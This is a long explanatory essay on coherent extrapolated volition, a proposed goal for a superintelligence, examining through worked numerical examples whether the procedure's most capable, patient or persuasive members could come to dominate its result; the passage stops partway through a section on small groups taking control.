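# How coherent extrapolated volition combines people's preferences, and whether its most capable members would dominate

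## What coherent extrapolated volition is, and what it would mean for some members to dominate

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligence, a machine far better than humans at reasoning and planning. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such a machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought for longer and had more of the character they wish they had. Under his proposal, the machine should act only where those improved wishes agree strongly enough. Yudkowsky wrote the essay at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nobody has built a machine that could carry out the proposal or computed a CEV for any group of people.

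Coherent extrapolated volition starts from the preferences of everyone now alive, but it is hard to tell whether its outcome would still depend on all of them.

### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls this request Fred's decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A helper who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand over B, slip the diamond into A, or let him learn from the mistake. Which of these is best is debatable, but a helper who looks only at the request won't see that Fred has asked for the wrong box.

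The diamond case is easy because a single fact separates Fred from what he wants. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what his volition would be about the code of a superintelligence. It would take years of learning before Fred had an opinion, and different courses of learning would probably leave him with different ones. Even so, today's Fred would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, though he knows neither what a paperclip is nor what a solar system is. His volition is clear on some matters and hazy on others. (The essay has rough measures for this: spread for unpredictability, muddle for self-contradiction, and distance for how hard the result would be to explain to the present Fred.)

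CEV asks the same thing about all of humankind. It is what we would ask for, in Yudkowsky's words, "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", followed by several further conditions. Clause by clause:

- "Knew more": correct mistakes of fact, such as Fred's about the box.
- "Thought faster": allow the time and brainpower to find better means. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a much simpler one.
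- "Were more the people we wished we were": leave out impulses that the person would disown. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, so the killing is no part of his volition.
- "Had grown up farther together": extrapolate people in one another's company, because nobody forms their views in a padded cell.
- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": keep options open on matters that hang on choices people have yet to make.
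- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": act on wishes that add up across people, and hold back where they cancel out.
- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": use only those desires that the person would want the procedure to use.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted": let the outcome rewrite the procedure itself.

The people whose volitions go into this are the extrapolation base, and each of them is a member.

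### What the proposal was for

Programmers will have to give a superintelligence its goal. Yudkowsky feared that sincere programmers would give it a short list of moral principles without thinking about what would happen if the list was wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a reference site that carried much of his writing, illustrates this worry with the ancient Greeks. Had they built such a machine and written in their own values, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle, which by our standards would have ruined the future. The article proposes that they should instead have given the machine the question "What would we want if we knew more and had considered more arguments?"

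People who disagree about values might still agree on that question. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but both trust experiment to settle it. The comparison is limited because an electron has one mass, whereas Arbital acknowledges that different people probably don't have the same moral question in mind.

The essay also appeals to fairness, describing the programmers as "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says that refusing to build in the programmers' favourite values is "the first thing, the last thing, and the middle thing" he has to say about friendly AI. He also hoped this approach would give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI. To test the idea, he imagines religious terrorists who are building an AI and wonder what advice they would give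 an enemy in the same position. Any advice general enough to rescue the enemy from his errors is advice they should take themselves. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) retells the story and accepts its call for caution, but does not find it very useful to suppose that humanity has a hidden shared goal for an AI to discover.

The programmers who set up CEV still have an outsized effect on its result, even before considering whether some members would dominate. As Yudkowsky writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The programmers write the first version of the procedure, the initial dynamic, and he allows that different acceptable first versions might settle into different final ones.

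### Its standing now

Yudkowsky called the essay "already obsolete" in its own text, but he withdrew only part of it. He had confused CEV as a first procedure for finding out what system people would want with CEV as a lasting arrangement for people to live under. He now thought his rules on how much agreement the AI needs before it acts belonged mainly to the lasting arrangement. In a first procedure, they might make it too hard for a clear improvement to replace bad rules. He also said he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

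The Arbital page on CEV defends it at length, but as a target for later. According to the page, a project's first advanced AI should do some limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, and people could agree in advance to try CEV next. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list by Yudkowsky last updated in May 2025, calls CEV unworkable on a first attempt because what the machine would have to learn is too strange and complicated to teach in one go. *Aligned to whom?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still puts CEV forward but warns that arguing over its details is a distraction as long as nobody can aim a superintelligence at anything precisely.

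Other papers depart further from CEV. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts it as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV still defines the right answer as whatever humanity would want, which leaves the whole extrapolation problem unsolved, whereas people can check accuracy and competence today. Both objections concern whether CEV has an answer or whether anyone could find it. Even if it has one and someone can find it, there is still the question of whose wishes the answer would depend on.

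### Drifting apart, and falling under one person's sway

People who worry about CEV often conflate the concern that members' views would diverge as they learned and reflected with the concern that a few members would come to decide the outcome. Either can happen without the other, as a small invented case shows.

Ana, Ben and Chloe must decide what percentage of a forest to leave wild. They initially favour 40, 50 and 60, and the result will be the average of their views after reflection.

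Suppose reflection makes everyone more extreme, so that each person ends up four times as far from 50 as they started. Ana ends at 10, Ben stays at 50 and Chloe ends at 90. They disagree far more than before, but the average is still 50. They also have equal influence, because if any one of them had started a point higher, the average would have risen by one and a third points.

Suppose instead that they talk until they agree, and that Ben and Chloe defer heavily to Ana. Their shared view is eight tenths of Ana's starting view plus a tenth of each of the others', which gives 32 + 5 + 6 = 43. All three sincerely favour 43, but raising Ana's starting view by one point would have raised the result by 0.8, while raising Ben's or Chloe's by one point would have raised it by only 0.1.

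CEV would act where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, rather than taking an average. According to Arbital, the AI should stop people from being turned into paperclips, which nearly everyone would oppose, but stay out of their choice of pizza toppings. It would presumably hold back with Ana at 10 and Chloe at 90, but it would go ahead with all three at 43, because they would agree perfectly. Holding back when people disagree therefore does nothing to limit concentrated influence, which may even remove the disagreement that would make the AI hold back.

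People's extrapolated views could also agree without anyone dominating. If 43 were the right answer and everyone who thought for long enough would reach it, nobody's starting view would matter. Yudkowsky leaves room for a single moral theory of that kind but thinks it quite unlikely. A more moderate guess, in *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, is that extrapolated views would largely converge on whether enslaving people is bad and less so on tastes in ice cream. They need not converge on everything, because, as *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) points out, people already have many differing preferences that cause no conflict.

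### Measuring influence

The forest case already uses the definition that the argument needs. A member's influence is how much the collective result would change if that member had started with different preferences and everyone else had started with the same ones. (Yudkowsky uses the word for something else, the force with which the AI acts on the world.) Divide each member's influence by the total and the shares add up to one. One number then summarises how evenly they are spread, the effective number of members:

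N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where s₁ is the first member's share, and so on. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. With shares of 1/3 each, the squares add up to 1/3 and N is 3. With shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 they add up to 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, and N is about 1.5: three people, but in effect one and a half. Under a dictator N is 1. Domination means that the starting preferences of one or a few members nearly fix the result, so that N is small however large the group. If one person held half of the influence over eight billion people, and the rest shared the other half equally, N would be about 4.

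Measuring members' influence by making small changes to their starting preferences can mislead. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe take the middle of their three starting views, which is Ben's 50. Moving Ana's view by a point doesn't change the result, but moving Ben's does, so Ben is a dictator on that test. Yet if Ana had started at 55, the result would have been 55. A fair test averages each member's influence over the whole range of views that each member might have started with. If all three could equally well have held any of those views, they have equal influence.

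N can also be misleading when a large group dominates. Suppose that 1 per cent of eight billion people, or 80 million, held 90 per cent of the influence, divided equally among them. N would be about 99 million, which seems high enough to rule out domination, even though a small minority would hold most of the influence. N is useful for detecting domination by an individual or a small clique, but detecting it by a larger class of people requires adding up their shares.

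### Who might dominate, and by what route

Arbital describes members who all enter with equal weight, but they differ greatly in knowledge, skill at reasoning, persuasiveness, patience (how little they discount the distant future), resources and allies. Some of these advantages might not survive extrapolation. If everyone came to know what the AI knows and think as fast as it does, as Arbital puts it, gaps in knowledge and speed would close. The 2004 essay says only "more", without setting a common level, so adding to what each person already has could leave the gaps in place. Patience and persuasiveness seem more like character traits, and nothing in the formula obviously equalizes them. Resources and allies would count only if the procedure took account of people's actual positions in the world.

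There are five routes by which such advantages could turn into influence:

- Weights: the procedure could multiply some members' preferences by a larger number from the outset, for instance in proportion to their present power.
- Bargaining: if members settle their differences by negotiation, those with the least to lose from a breakdown can hold out for more.
- Change over time: patient members might give up some of their say now for a larger say later.
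- Persuasion: a member who changes other people's minds while they "grow up together" plants his own starting preferences in their volitions.
- Rewriting the rules: members who are ahead at the moment when the procedure revises itself could use the revision to stay ahead.

Opinions differ sharply on how bad domination would be in the extreme case, where one person's volition decides everything. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, a post of April 2026, argues that much of what looks like evil in rulers comes from what they must do to keep power. It argues that even a brutal ruler, freed from that need and given time to reflect, would probably fill the future with flourishing people, which would be better than an empty universe. The post still favours broad representation, partly so that nobody has a reason to race for control. One commenter answered that plenty of people enjoy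 terrorising others for its own sake, and rated the prospect as worse than extinction. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply from May, also disagrees with the post. Domination would be mainly unfair if the optimists are right, but it could be a catastrophe if they are wrong. It's hard to be confident in either side, because the dispute rests on intuitions about how people would change under conditions that nobody has ever lived in.

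The measure of influence also doesn't capture how a member gained that influence. Suppose Dora has looked inside box B and tells Fred what she saw. Fred changes his choice because of her, but if she would have told him the truth whatever her preferences were, those preferences made no difference and her measured influence is zero. Suppose instead that Dora convinces Fred that diamonds are a vain thing to want, and that she would have argued the opposite if her own tastes were different. Her preferences then decide what he wants. N would be the same whether she used an argument that Fred would accept after checking every step or flattered him and wore him down, though most people would object much more to the second.

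One question Yudkowsky answers in the essay raises the possibility of a good kind of influence, since a rare person's vision might be just what most people would want once they were wiser. He answers that extrapolating everyone should then find that vision, with no need to put Earth's future in the hands of "our best". He wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make people nicer, and he expects that people's volitions might rule out some other ways in which ideas spread. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) sort the ways people sway one another in conversation into 42 techniques under seven strategies. They asked 164 people in the UK how they perceived these techniques, to learn how the public understands persuasion, manipulation and coercion. Yudkowsky leaves it to the extrapolated volitions to decide which kinds of influence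 to allow, which is awkward if a manipulator has already helped shape them.

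## How one person's wishes are extrapolated, and when small differences grow

Before CEV can combine people's wishes, it has to work out what each person would want. This step could give people unequal influence even if the procedure later weights them equally, because reflection might preserve one person's starting preferences but not another's.

### From a mind to a range of wishes

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that models each person's mind, in as much detail as it needs, and predicts how that person would turn out after certain upgrades. In his examples, someone inserts new knowledge into the person's mind, has them sit down and think for a year, or sees what they believe after growing up for fifty years. The AI only has to estimate the outcome, and he suspects that many fine details of a mind wouldn't affect it. (He hopes that it could do this without simulating anyone so finely that the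 simulation became a person.)

Yudkowsky gave a more exact account of the knowledge upgrade in a LessWrong comment on a post by Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (crazy88). In his example, someone is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An accurate model of this person will predict that they drink it. The AI should therefore separate what the person believes from what they ultimately value, replace the beliefs with its own, and run the model again. The corrected model predicts that the person would ask for water. Yudkowsky didn't expect beliefs and values to be so easy to separate in real minds. An accurate model of how someone decides would be very messy, and he thought getting consistent preferences out of it would take more than replacing some beliefs and running it forward.

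The upgrade to self-control starts from the kind of person someone wishes they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve, the AI would model a Fred with less hatred and find that he was horrified by his earlier plan. This upgrade can make people easier to predict. For example, someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, if they were nicer, predictably move to Australia. It can also make people harder to predict, because someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to be will also be uncertain about hundreds of other decisions.

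Yudkowsky therefore expects the AI to produce a range of possible wishes for each person, with no guarantee that one of them is the right answer. He says that no amount of computing power could predict a person perfectly, because chance events at the quantum level could lead the same person to develop differently. He describes the results by their spread (unpredictability), muddle (self-contradiction) and distance (from what the present person could understand). He expected to replace these measures once he had a better theory.

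If someone will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably won't, their volition has no spread about it. If they have a 30 per cent chance of wanting one, their volition has some spread, whether the outcome is truly random or too hard to work out.

Someone is muddled about bananas if they wouldn't want a banana when they got one, but would complain indignantly if they didn't get one. Fred would be muddled about the diamond if he refused to consider that it might be in box B, refused to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, and was still outraged to find box A empty.

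Yudkowsky distinguishes three distances between people and their extrapolated volition. At short distance, people would readily agree with their volition once they heard it explained. At medium distance, as with Fred's change of heart about Steve, they would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. He thinks that people who want to help a friend should stop at short distance, because they are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering. He would let the AI go further, but whether to trust people's long-distance volitions would depend on their medium-distance ones.

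Distance can grow quickly because learning gives people new things to want, as well as better ways to get what they already want. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, would eventually die out. Correcting the hunter-gatherer's beliefs about hunting would not lead to the computer scientist's question.

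### When nearly identical people end far apart

Suppose we can write a person's view on a question as a number, and two people start 0.01 apart. Each then goes through 50 steps of reflection.

If every step multiplies the gap by 0.9, it ends at 0.01 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.00005, so reflection almost erases the difference. If every step multiplies the gap by 1.1, it ends at 0.01 × 1.1⁵⁰, or about 1.17, more than a hundred times its original size. The two rules give similar results over a single step, so watching people reflect for an afternoon might not tell us which rule applies.

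Views can't usually keep moving apart forever, so a more realistic rule has places where they settle. Let each step replace a view x with

x + 0.1(x − x³)

Near zero, x³ is tiny, so each step multiplies the view by about 1.1. Near +1 or −1, x and x³ almost cancel out and the view stops moving. Someone who starts at +0.01 reaches 0.78 after 50 steps and is practically at +1 after 100. Someone who starts at −0.01 ends at −1. The gap between them grows from 0.02 to 2, the most it can reach under this rule.

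But two people who start at 0.50 and 0.51 both end at +1, and after 50 steps they are less than 0.00001 apart. Under this rule, a small difference changes where someone ends up only if they start near the boundary at zero. If people's starting views were spread evenly between −1 and +1, raising them all by 0.01 would change where one person in 200 ends up.

That is less reassuring about a whole person than about any single question. Suppose someone's outlook depends on 100 unrelated questions of this kind, and a passing mood shifts each starting view by 0.01. The chance that the person ends up on the other side of at least one question is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. If one of the questions is what kind of person to become, a different answer to it could change many of the other answers.

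Nobody knows which of these rules human reflection follows, and it may well follow different rules for different people. That possibility matters for domination. Ana, Ben and Chloe again start at 40, 50 and 60 on how much of the forest to leave wild, and the result is again the average of their views after reflection. Each of them now reflects alone for ten steps. Every step multiplies Ana's distance from 50 by 1.1, and multiplies Ben's and Chloe's by 0.9. (Ben starts at 50, so he stays there.)

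Raising Ana's starting view by one point now raises her final view by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 points. The same change to Ben's or Chloe's raises theirs by only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Ana therefore has 79 per cent of the influence and Ben and Chloe have 11 per cent each, so the effective number of members is about 1.6. This is nearly as lopsided as when Ben and Chloe deferred to her, although here nobody has deferred to anyone. The procedure counts all three final views equally, but Ben's and Chloe's starting views have little effect on the result.

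This might not be unfair. Perhaps the evidence supports 50, which is why Chloe moved towards it and why Ben would have done the same from any other start. If so, we shouldn't mind their starting views losing most of their effect. Ana's case is more troubling. She would hold most of the influence because something in her is unusually resistant to whatever moved Chloe, and that might be a deep conviction or a quirk.

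### The order of arguments

In 2008, a LessWrong commenter called Marcello objected that extrapolation might not lead to anything coherent. A person's mood when they hear an argument could affect whether they come to trust it, so hearing the same arguments in a different order might leave them with different values.

The two-destination rule shows how that could happen. Suppose someone starts at exactly zero and hears two arguments, one that pushes them up by 0.05 and one that pushes them down by 0.05. If they hear the upward argument first and then reflect for 20 steps, they reach about 0.32. The downward argument then brings them back only to about 0.27, and they go on to +1. If they hear the same two arguments in the opposite order, they end at −1.

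Defenders of CEV have replied that a better-informed person would know about order effects. Most people wouldn't want their values to depend on such an accident, so they would keep reflecting until they found values that didn't. This reply is good but incomplete. Someone who knows that order matters could, for instance, hear both arguments before reflecting on either.

In the example, though, that person would stay at zero, avoiding the accident but still without an answer. Several sets of values might also each be stable once someone has reached them, and knowing about order effects wouldn't tell the person which set to adopt. An AI could in principle get an excellent estimate of the person's spread by trying every order and seeing how often each conclusion came up, although ten arguments already allow more than 3.6 million orders.

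Yudkowsky answered Marcello that the AI should act only where coherence exists. Critics on the forum have since replied that it may exist hardly anywhere, which seems too strong. One defender thought that no order of arguments could persuade a well-informed person that wiping out all life on Earth would be good, and most people seem unlikely to be close to the boundary on that question.

Another commenter didn't much mind that the procedure might be chaotic. He imagined a thousand copies of one thoughtful person living together comfortably and debating what the AI should do until a large majority agreed on a plan. Slightly different versions of this set-up might choose quite different futures, but he would be happy with one picked at random. Yudkowsky is similarly relaxed about chance. He says a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might greatly affect humanity's future, and credits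 Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* with starting him on this line of thought.

The role of chance in extrapolation is easier to accept if chance affects different people differently. Yudkowsky suggests that a whole population might be easier to predict than one person. An AI could be 99 per cent sure that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to something, without knowing how any particular person would vote. This works if the chance influences on each person are independent. If a million people start at zero and each hears the two arguments in a random order, about half will end on each side. But if the AI presents the arguments to all of them in the same order, all million end on the same side, and CEV would act on their unanimous view. The opposite order would have made them unanimous for the other side, so someone who controlled the order could choose the result.

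### Ideal advisers

Philosophers have worked on extrapolating one person's wishes for much longer. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's good is what they would want if they could accurately foresee the consequences of every action open to them. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out a problem with asking what a fully informed person would want. Someone who wants to see a film may need to look up the showtimes, but their fully informed self would already know them and wouldn't want to look. Several philosophers have therefore asked what the informed self would advise the actual person to do. Connie Rosati called theories of this kind ideal-advisor theories in 1995.

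David Sobel had made four objections to such theories the year before. One is that a person has too many advisers, because people's outlooks change. The ideal version of someone at 20 may disagree with the ideal version of that person at 60, and choosing between them seems arbitrary.

Two more objections concern experience. Sobel thinks that people can judge some lives only by living them, but that living one life may keep a person from living another with an open mind. An adviser could perhaps live every life in turn, forgetting each one before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life of religious devotion after living a thousand others might be nothing like having been devout, so the adviser could still misjudge that life, and the process might also drive the adviser insane.

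Finally, Sobel worries that an adviser used to near-perfection might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as some of us might think death better than surviving with severe brain damage.

Muehlhauser and Williamson think that CEV can escape most of these objections. They borrow the idea of a parliament from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of the same person, starting from different times and developing along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade with one another to settle their disagreements. No version needs amnesia, because each follows only one path. They concede that this helps less with the problem of the gloomy adviser and that no member of the parliament will have lived every life. They also concede that if most of the paths lead to madness, a randomly selected parliament will be mad.

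Domination could also occur within a single person's parliament. If the versions trade votes, a patient or stubborn version of Fred might get its way over the others, and that version alone would represent Fred when the AI combined his wishes with everyone else's. Muehlhauser and Williamson don't specify the voting and trading rules closely enough to tell whether this would happen.

Yudkowsky answered the objections about death and experience in the same discussion thread. People tend to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, and he suspected this was why the adviser recoiled from ordinary life. Judging everything by gains and losses from one's current position already makes people's choices inconsistent, so an AI would have to convert those judgements into preferences about outcomes anyway. An adviser with the converted preferences would no longer see an ordinary life as a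 terrible loss, and would see improvements to it as large gains. Another commenter suggested that the adviser would do better to raise the ordinary person to its own level than to recommend death.

Yudkowsky doubted that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a splendid idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason in his extrapolated volition to give him any. This is persuasive for heroin, but it is less clear what to say about parenthood or religious conversion. These also change what people value, and people who have been through them often say that nobody else can understand the experience.

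The main defence offered for CEV is that it has a more modest aim than the philosophers' theories. An ideal-advisor theory is meant to explain what it is for something to be good for a person, so a single absurd result could refute it. CEV only has to help an AI learn what people value, well enough for the outcome to be good. This defence is fair, but it assumes that people already have values for the AI to learn.

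### Who decides how to idealise

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a single right procedure for idealising a person's values. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he compares people with an imaginary robot whose goal, making paperclips, is written in one part of its program. We could make that robot far more intelligent and still check that it had the same goal. Humans have no such separate part, and our beliefs, habits and desires are tangled together. On the view he is examining, a person's true values are whatever the idealisation produces, so we can't choose the right procedure by checking which one leaves those values unchanged.

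One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Should an altruist's idealised self read it? It looks like brainwashing from outside, but the altruist would afterwards regard it as a revelation. If the procedure includes the novel, and it converts every altruist but leaves egoists unchanged, the result will reflect the egoists' starting preferences but not the altruists'.

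"Full information" is a less neutral rule than it sounds. It would include every novel, and Carlsmith points out that someone who read the same books in a different order could turn out differently. He adds that knowing all the facts doesn't settle conflicts between a person's desires. The person who knew everything might also be so changed that we had no reason to trust them. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons he can't grasp. He would rather have happy puppies, and can't tell whether this adviser has discovered something precious or gone wrong.

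People's present attitudes are a poor basis for choosing how to extrapolate their wishes, because people are as conflicted about how to reflect as they are about everything else, and some would choose a procedure that locked in their current errors. Asking what procedure they would choose after idealisation is circular, and almost any procedure could win the approval of the person it produces. For example, if someone brainwashed Fred into loving paperclips, he might well approve of the brainwashing afterwards.

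Yudkowsky tried to avoid this circle in 2004. His AI would first ask what a person would call wise if they knew more and thought faster. It can't start by asking what they would call wise if they were wiser, because it doesn't yet know what "wiser" means. It would then ask what the improved person would call wise, and so on, keeping track of how far each version is from the present person. He compares this to climbing a mountain, with the person's present self as the foothills. This gives the AI a starting point, but if the process can go in several directions, an early step could determine which final version of the person it reaches.

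It would help if all reasonable procedures gave the same result. The philosopher Michael Smith argued we can be fairly confident that fully rational people's desires would converge, but Sobel (1999) replied in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith hadn't adequately justified this. Carlsmith makes a weaker claim. His many possible idealised selves might disagree about a great deal, but he expects hardly any of them to devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. Beyond that, he thinks people have to decide for themselves what to value, and should treat their idealised selves as advisers they are free to ignore.

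Both this conclusion and Yudkowsky's position allow an AI to prevent disasters that nearly every version of nearly everyone would oppose. Yudkowsky thought of CEV as emergency first aid for civilisation, and wanted people to invent their own philosophies without consulting their extrapolated volitions. The objections are much more damaging to a CEV that tries to settle everything.

### Whether the upgrade closes gaps in ability

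Whether the upgrade would make members more equal depends on how it works. Suppose one person has an ability of 100 and another has 110, so the second is 10 per cent ahead.

Suppose two people start with abilities of 100 and 110. If the AI adds 1,000 to each, they reach 1,100 and 1,110, and the lead shrinks from 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent. If it multiplies each by ten, they reach 1,000 and 1,100, and the lead stays at 10 per cent. But the more able person might also improve at a faster rate. Suppose the first round raises the first person's ability by 10 per cent and the second person's by 11 per cent, and these rates keep rising in proportion to ability. After ten rounds they have about 613 and 989, a lead of 61 per cent. The lead grows because each round adds more ability than the one before, even though the second person is never more than one round ahead.

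These figures assume that ability can be measured on a scale where one person has ten times as much as another, and no such scale exists for wisdom or good judgement. They still show that improving everyone could have almost any effect on the gap between people.

Yudkowsky doesn't say whether everyone gets the same number of extra neurons, the same percentage increase, or as many as they need to reach some common level. He writes that "thought faster" includes thinking smarter, and covers "straightforward transforms of existing cognitive processes to use more computing power, more neurons". Enlarging the processes someone already has sounds closer to a percentage increase than to adding a fixed number.

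His sample upgrades could also affect the gaps between people in different ways. Replacing everyone's beliefs with the AI's would remove differences in factual knowledge, but a quicker or more careful thinker would get further in a year of thinking. Fifty years of growing up might widen that gap further, since people who are good at learning can use what they learn to learn more. Members could plausibly end up knowing the same facts but differing as much as ever, or more, in how well they reason from them and control their impulses.

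Better reasoning wouldn't give a member more influence if the AI extrapolated each member alone and then gave every result equal weight. It would start to matter if members could argue or bargain with one another during the extrapolation. It could also matter without any contact between them, because CEV gives clear wishes more force than muddled ones, and a better reasoner might resolve more of the contradictions in their own wishes.

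## How the 2004 proposal turns many volitions into one target

Once the AI has a range of possible wishes for each member, it has to work out where those wishes agree and whether they agree strongly enough for it to act. Yudkowsky's essay gives rules of thumb for this but no algorithm. These rules still show which kinds of member would have an advantage.

### From agreement to action

Suppose the question is whether to end ageing. The AI looks for coherence, which Yudkowsky defines as strong agreement among many people whose extrapolated wishes on the matter are clear and predictable. Coherence rises as more people actively want ageing to end, and falls as more people actively want it to continue. It also rises if supporters feel more strongly or have a more settled philosophy behind their wish. Opponents reduce it less if their wishes are muddled.

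The proposal considers how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so the majority does not automatically prevail. In the essay's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60 per cent. If most people vaguely liked the idea of ending ageing, but a tenth had thought it through and were firmly against it, the AI might leave ageing alone. People with no preference either way would not count towards either side.

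How much agreement the AI needs also depends on what it would do. Yudkowsky wanted it to be cautious about approving things and attentive to objections, so blocking something takes less agreement than bringing it about. Ruling out a narrow set of futures, such as those in which someone releases a particular plague, takes little agreement because nearly all other futures stay open, while steering everyone into one narrow future takes a great deal.

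Distance, muddle and spread all weaken a positive instruction ("do this") faster than they weaken a prohibition ("don't"). Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

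Where people's wishes are unpredictable, the AI leaves options open and waits for them to decide. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI must not guess, and should call a programmer or shut down safely. The proposal allows the answer "Humanity doesn't want anything in this sense." The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought this outcome likely. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he asked how a machine that stands down would prevent other people from building a superintelligence by another method.

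Yudkowsky expected more agreement than present politics would suggest. He reasoned that the hatreds of feuding peoples would cancel out, while the love Gandhi and Martin Luther King had for everyone would add up. If people's wishes still didn't cohere, he would let the AI try extrapolating people to a different distance, or taking the steps in one alternative order. It would have to stop at the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best. Even this small search could affect who wins. The religious terrorists in his thought experiment favour medium distance because they expect everyone to have accepted Islam by then.

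The result is a population's volition, and it may not match any individual's. If a different fifth of humanity opposes each of five proposed rules, every rule has 80 per cent support. But everyone objects to one of the five, so nobody would have chosen the whole set. Yudkowsky accepts such results because he wants emergency measures that are good enough across the range of what people might want.

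### What the rules leave blank

The essay calls the variables quantitative but gives no formula for combining them. It doesn't say whether muddle halves the force of a wish or nearly removes it. It also doesn't say that the AI would simply add up strengths. If the AI did, each person in the 10 per cent would have to count for as much as six people in the 60 per cent.

The essay also gives no common scale for the strength of a wish. It doesn't specify how much weight strong emotion should get compared with settled philosophy. Giving more weight to settled philosophy increases the advantage of members who reason well.

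The 2004 proposal also doesn't specify how much agreement the AI needs before it acts, and this matters just as much. If the AI needs nearly unanimous support, a small minority who think death is good for people could keep everyone else ageing. If it needs too little support, 99 per cent of people could agree to kill the other 1 per cent and take their property.

Human institutions have to choose a threshold for agreement or rely on judgement. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) gives the example of the US constitution, which can be amended only if three quarters of the states ratify the change. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards, works by "rough consensus". Its guidance is only that 51 per cent of a working group is too few and 99 per cent is more than enough. CEV's programmers couldn't let the extrapolated volitions choose the threshold, at least at first,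 because the AI would need one to tell what those volitions had decided.

### Rewriting the rules

The programmers' choices need not be permanent. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what procedure the extrapolated members would prefer and then replace itself with that, a step he calls renormalisation. The initial dynamic only has to be good enough to identify what they would choose, which might be a better way of extrapolating people, a constitution, a legislature, or no AI at all.

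Yudkowsky withdrew the coherence rules as fixed parts of the initial dynamic because rewriting the dynamic can't require too much agreement. If every change required a compromise, people who wanted to remove the compromise rule would have to compromise on that too. A "sufficiently strong win" might therefore have to be enough to rewrite the whole dynamic.

That solves one problem but worsens another, because a strong win could remove rules that protect minorities. Many constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2004) call it "dangerously simplistic" to use the same voting rule for amendments as for ordinary business. They show that many societies would vote to change any constitution that does so. Yudkowsky's revision departs even further from the practice of making constitutions harder to change, because he wanted compromise when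 people write rules but not when they write the rules for making rules.

The essay considers a case in which only 20 per cent of people turn out to be nice when the AI extrapolates them. The other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. They might also remove the 20 per cent from the extrapolation base, or make sure that they grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility".

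Among eight billion people, that would leave 1.6 billion with no influence, although the effective number of members would still be 6.4 billion if the rest had equal shares.

Yudkowsky considered building a list of inalienable rights into the proposal but decided against it. If he wrote down ten, he expected to get at least three wrong, and he thought that imposing them would amount to taking over the world. He also rejected giving everyone their own separate wish, because separate individuals would have no way to redesign the rules that connect them, while a collective procedure could still vote to become an individual one. He also worried that a system that extrapolated only what was in an infant's mind might never help the infant grow into an ordinary adult.

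This caution about irreversible steps is sensible, but it applies only to the programmers. Once the 80 per cent had removed everyone else, those people could not vote themselves back in. Yudkowsky guessed that the second version of the procedure would contain a bill of rights, perhaps one that bound all later versions, but whether it did would depend on who won the first round.

### Whether a small group could do the same

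While the original coherence rules apply, a small group has little chance of openly taking control. It would need many people's active agreement, and those who would lose influence would object strongly. In Yudkowsky's example, 10 per cent can counter a weak majority, so 90 per cent with clear objections should easily stop a small group.

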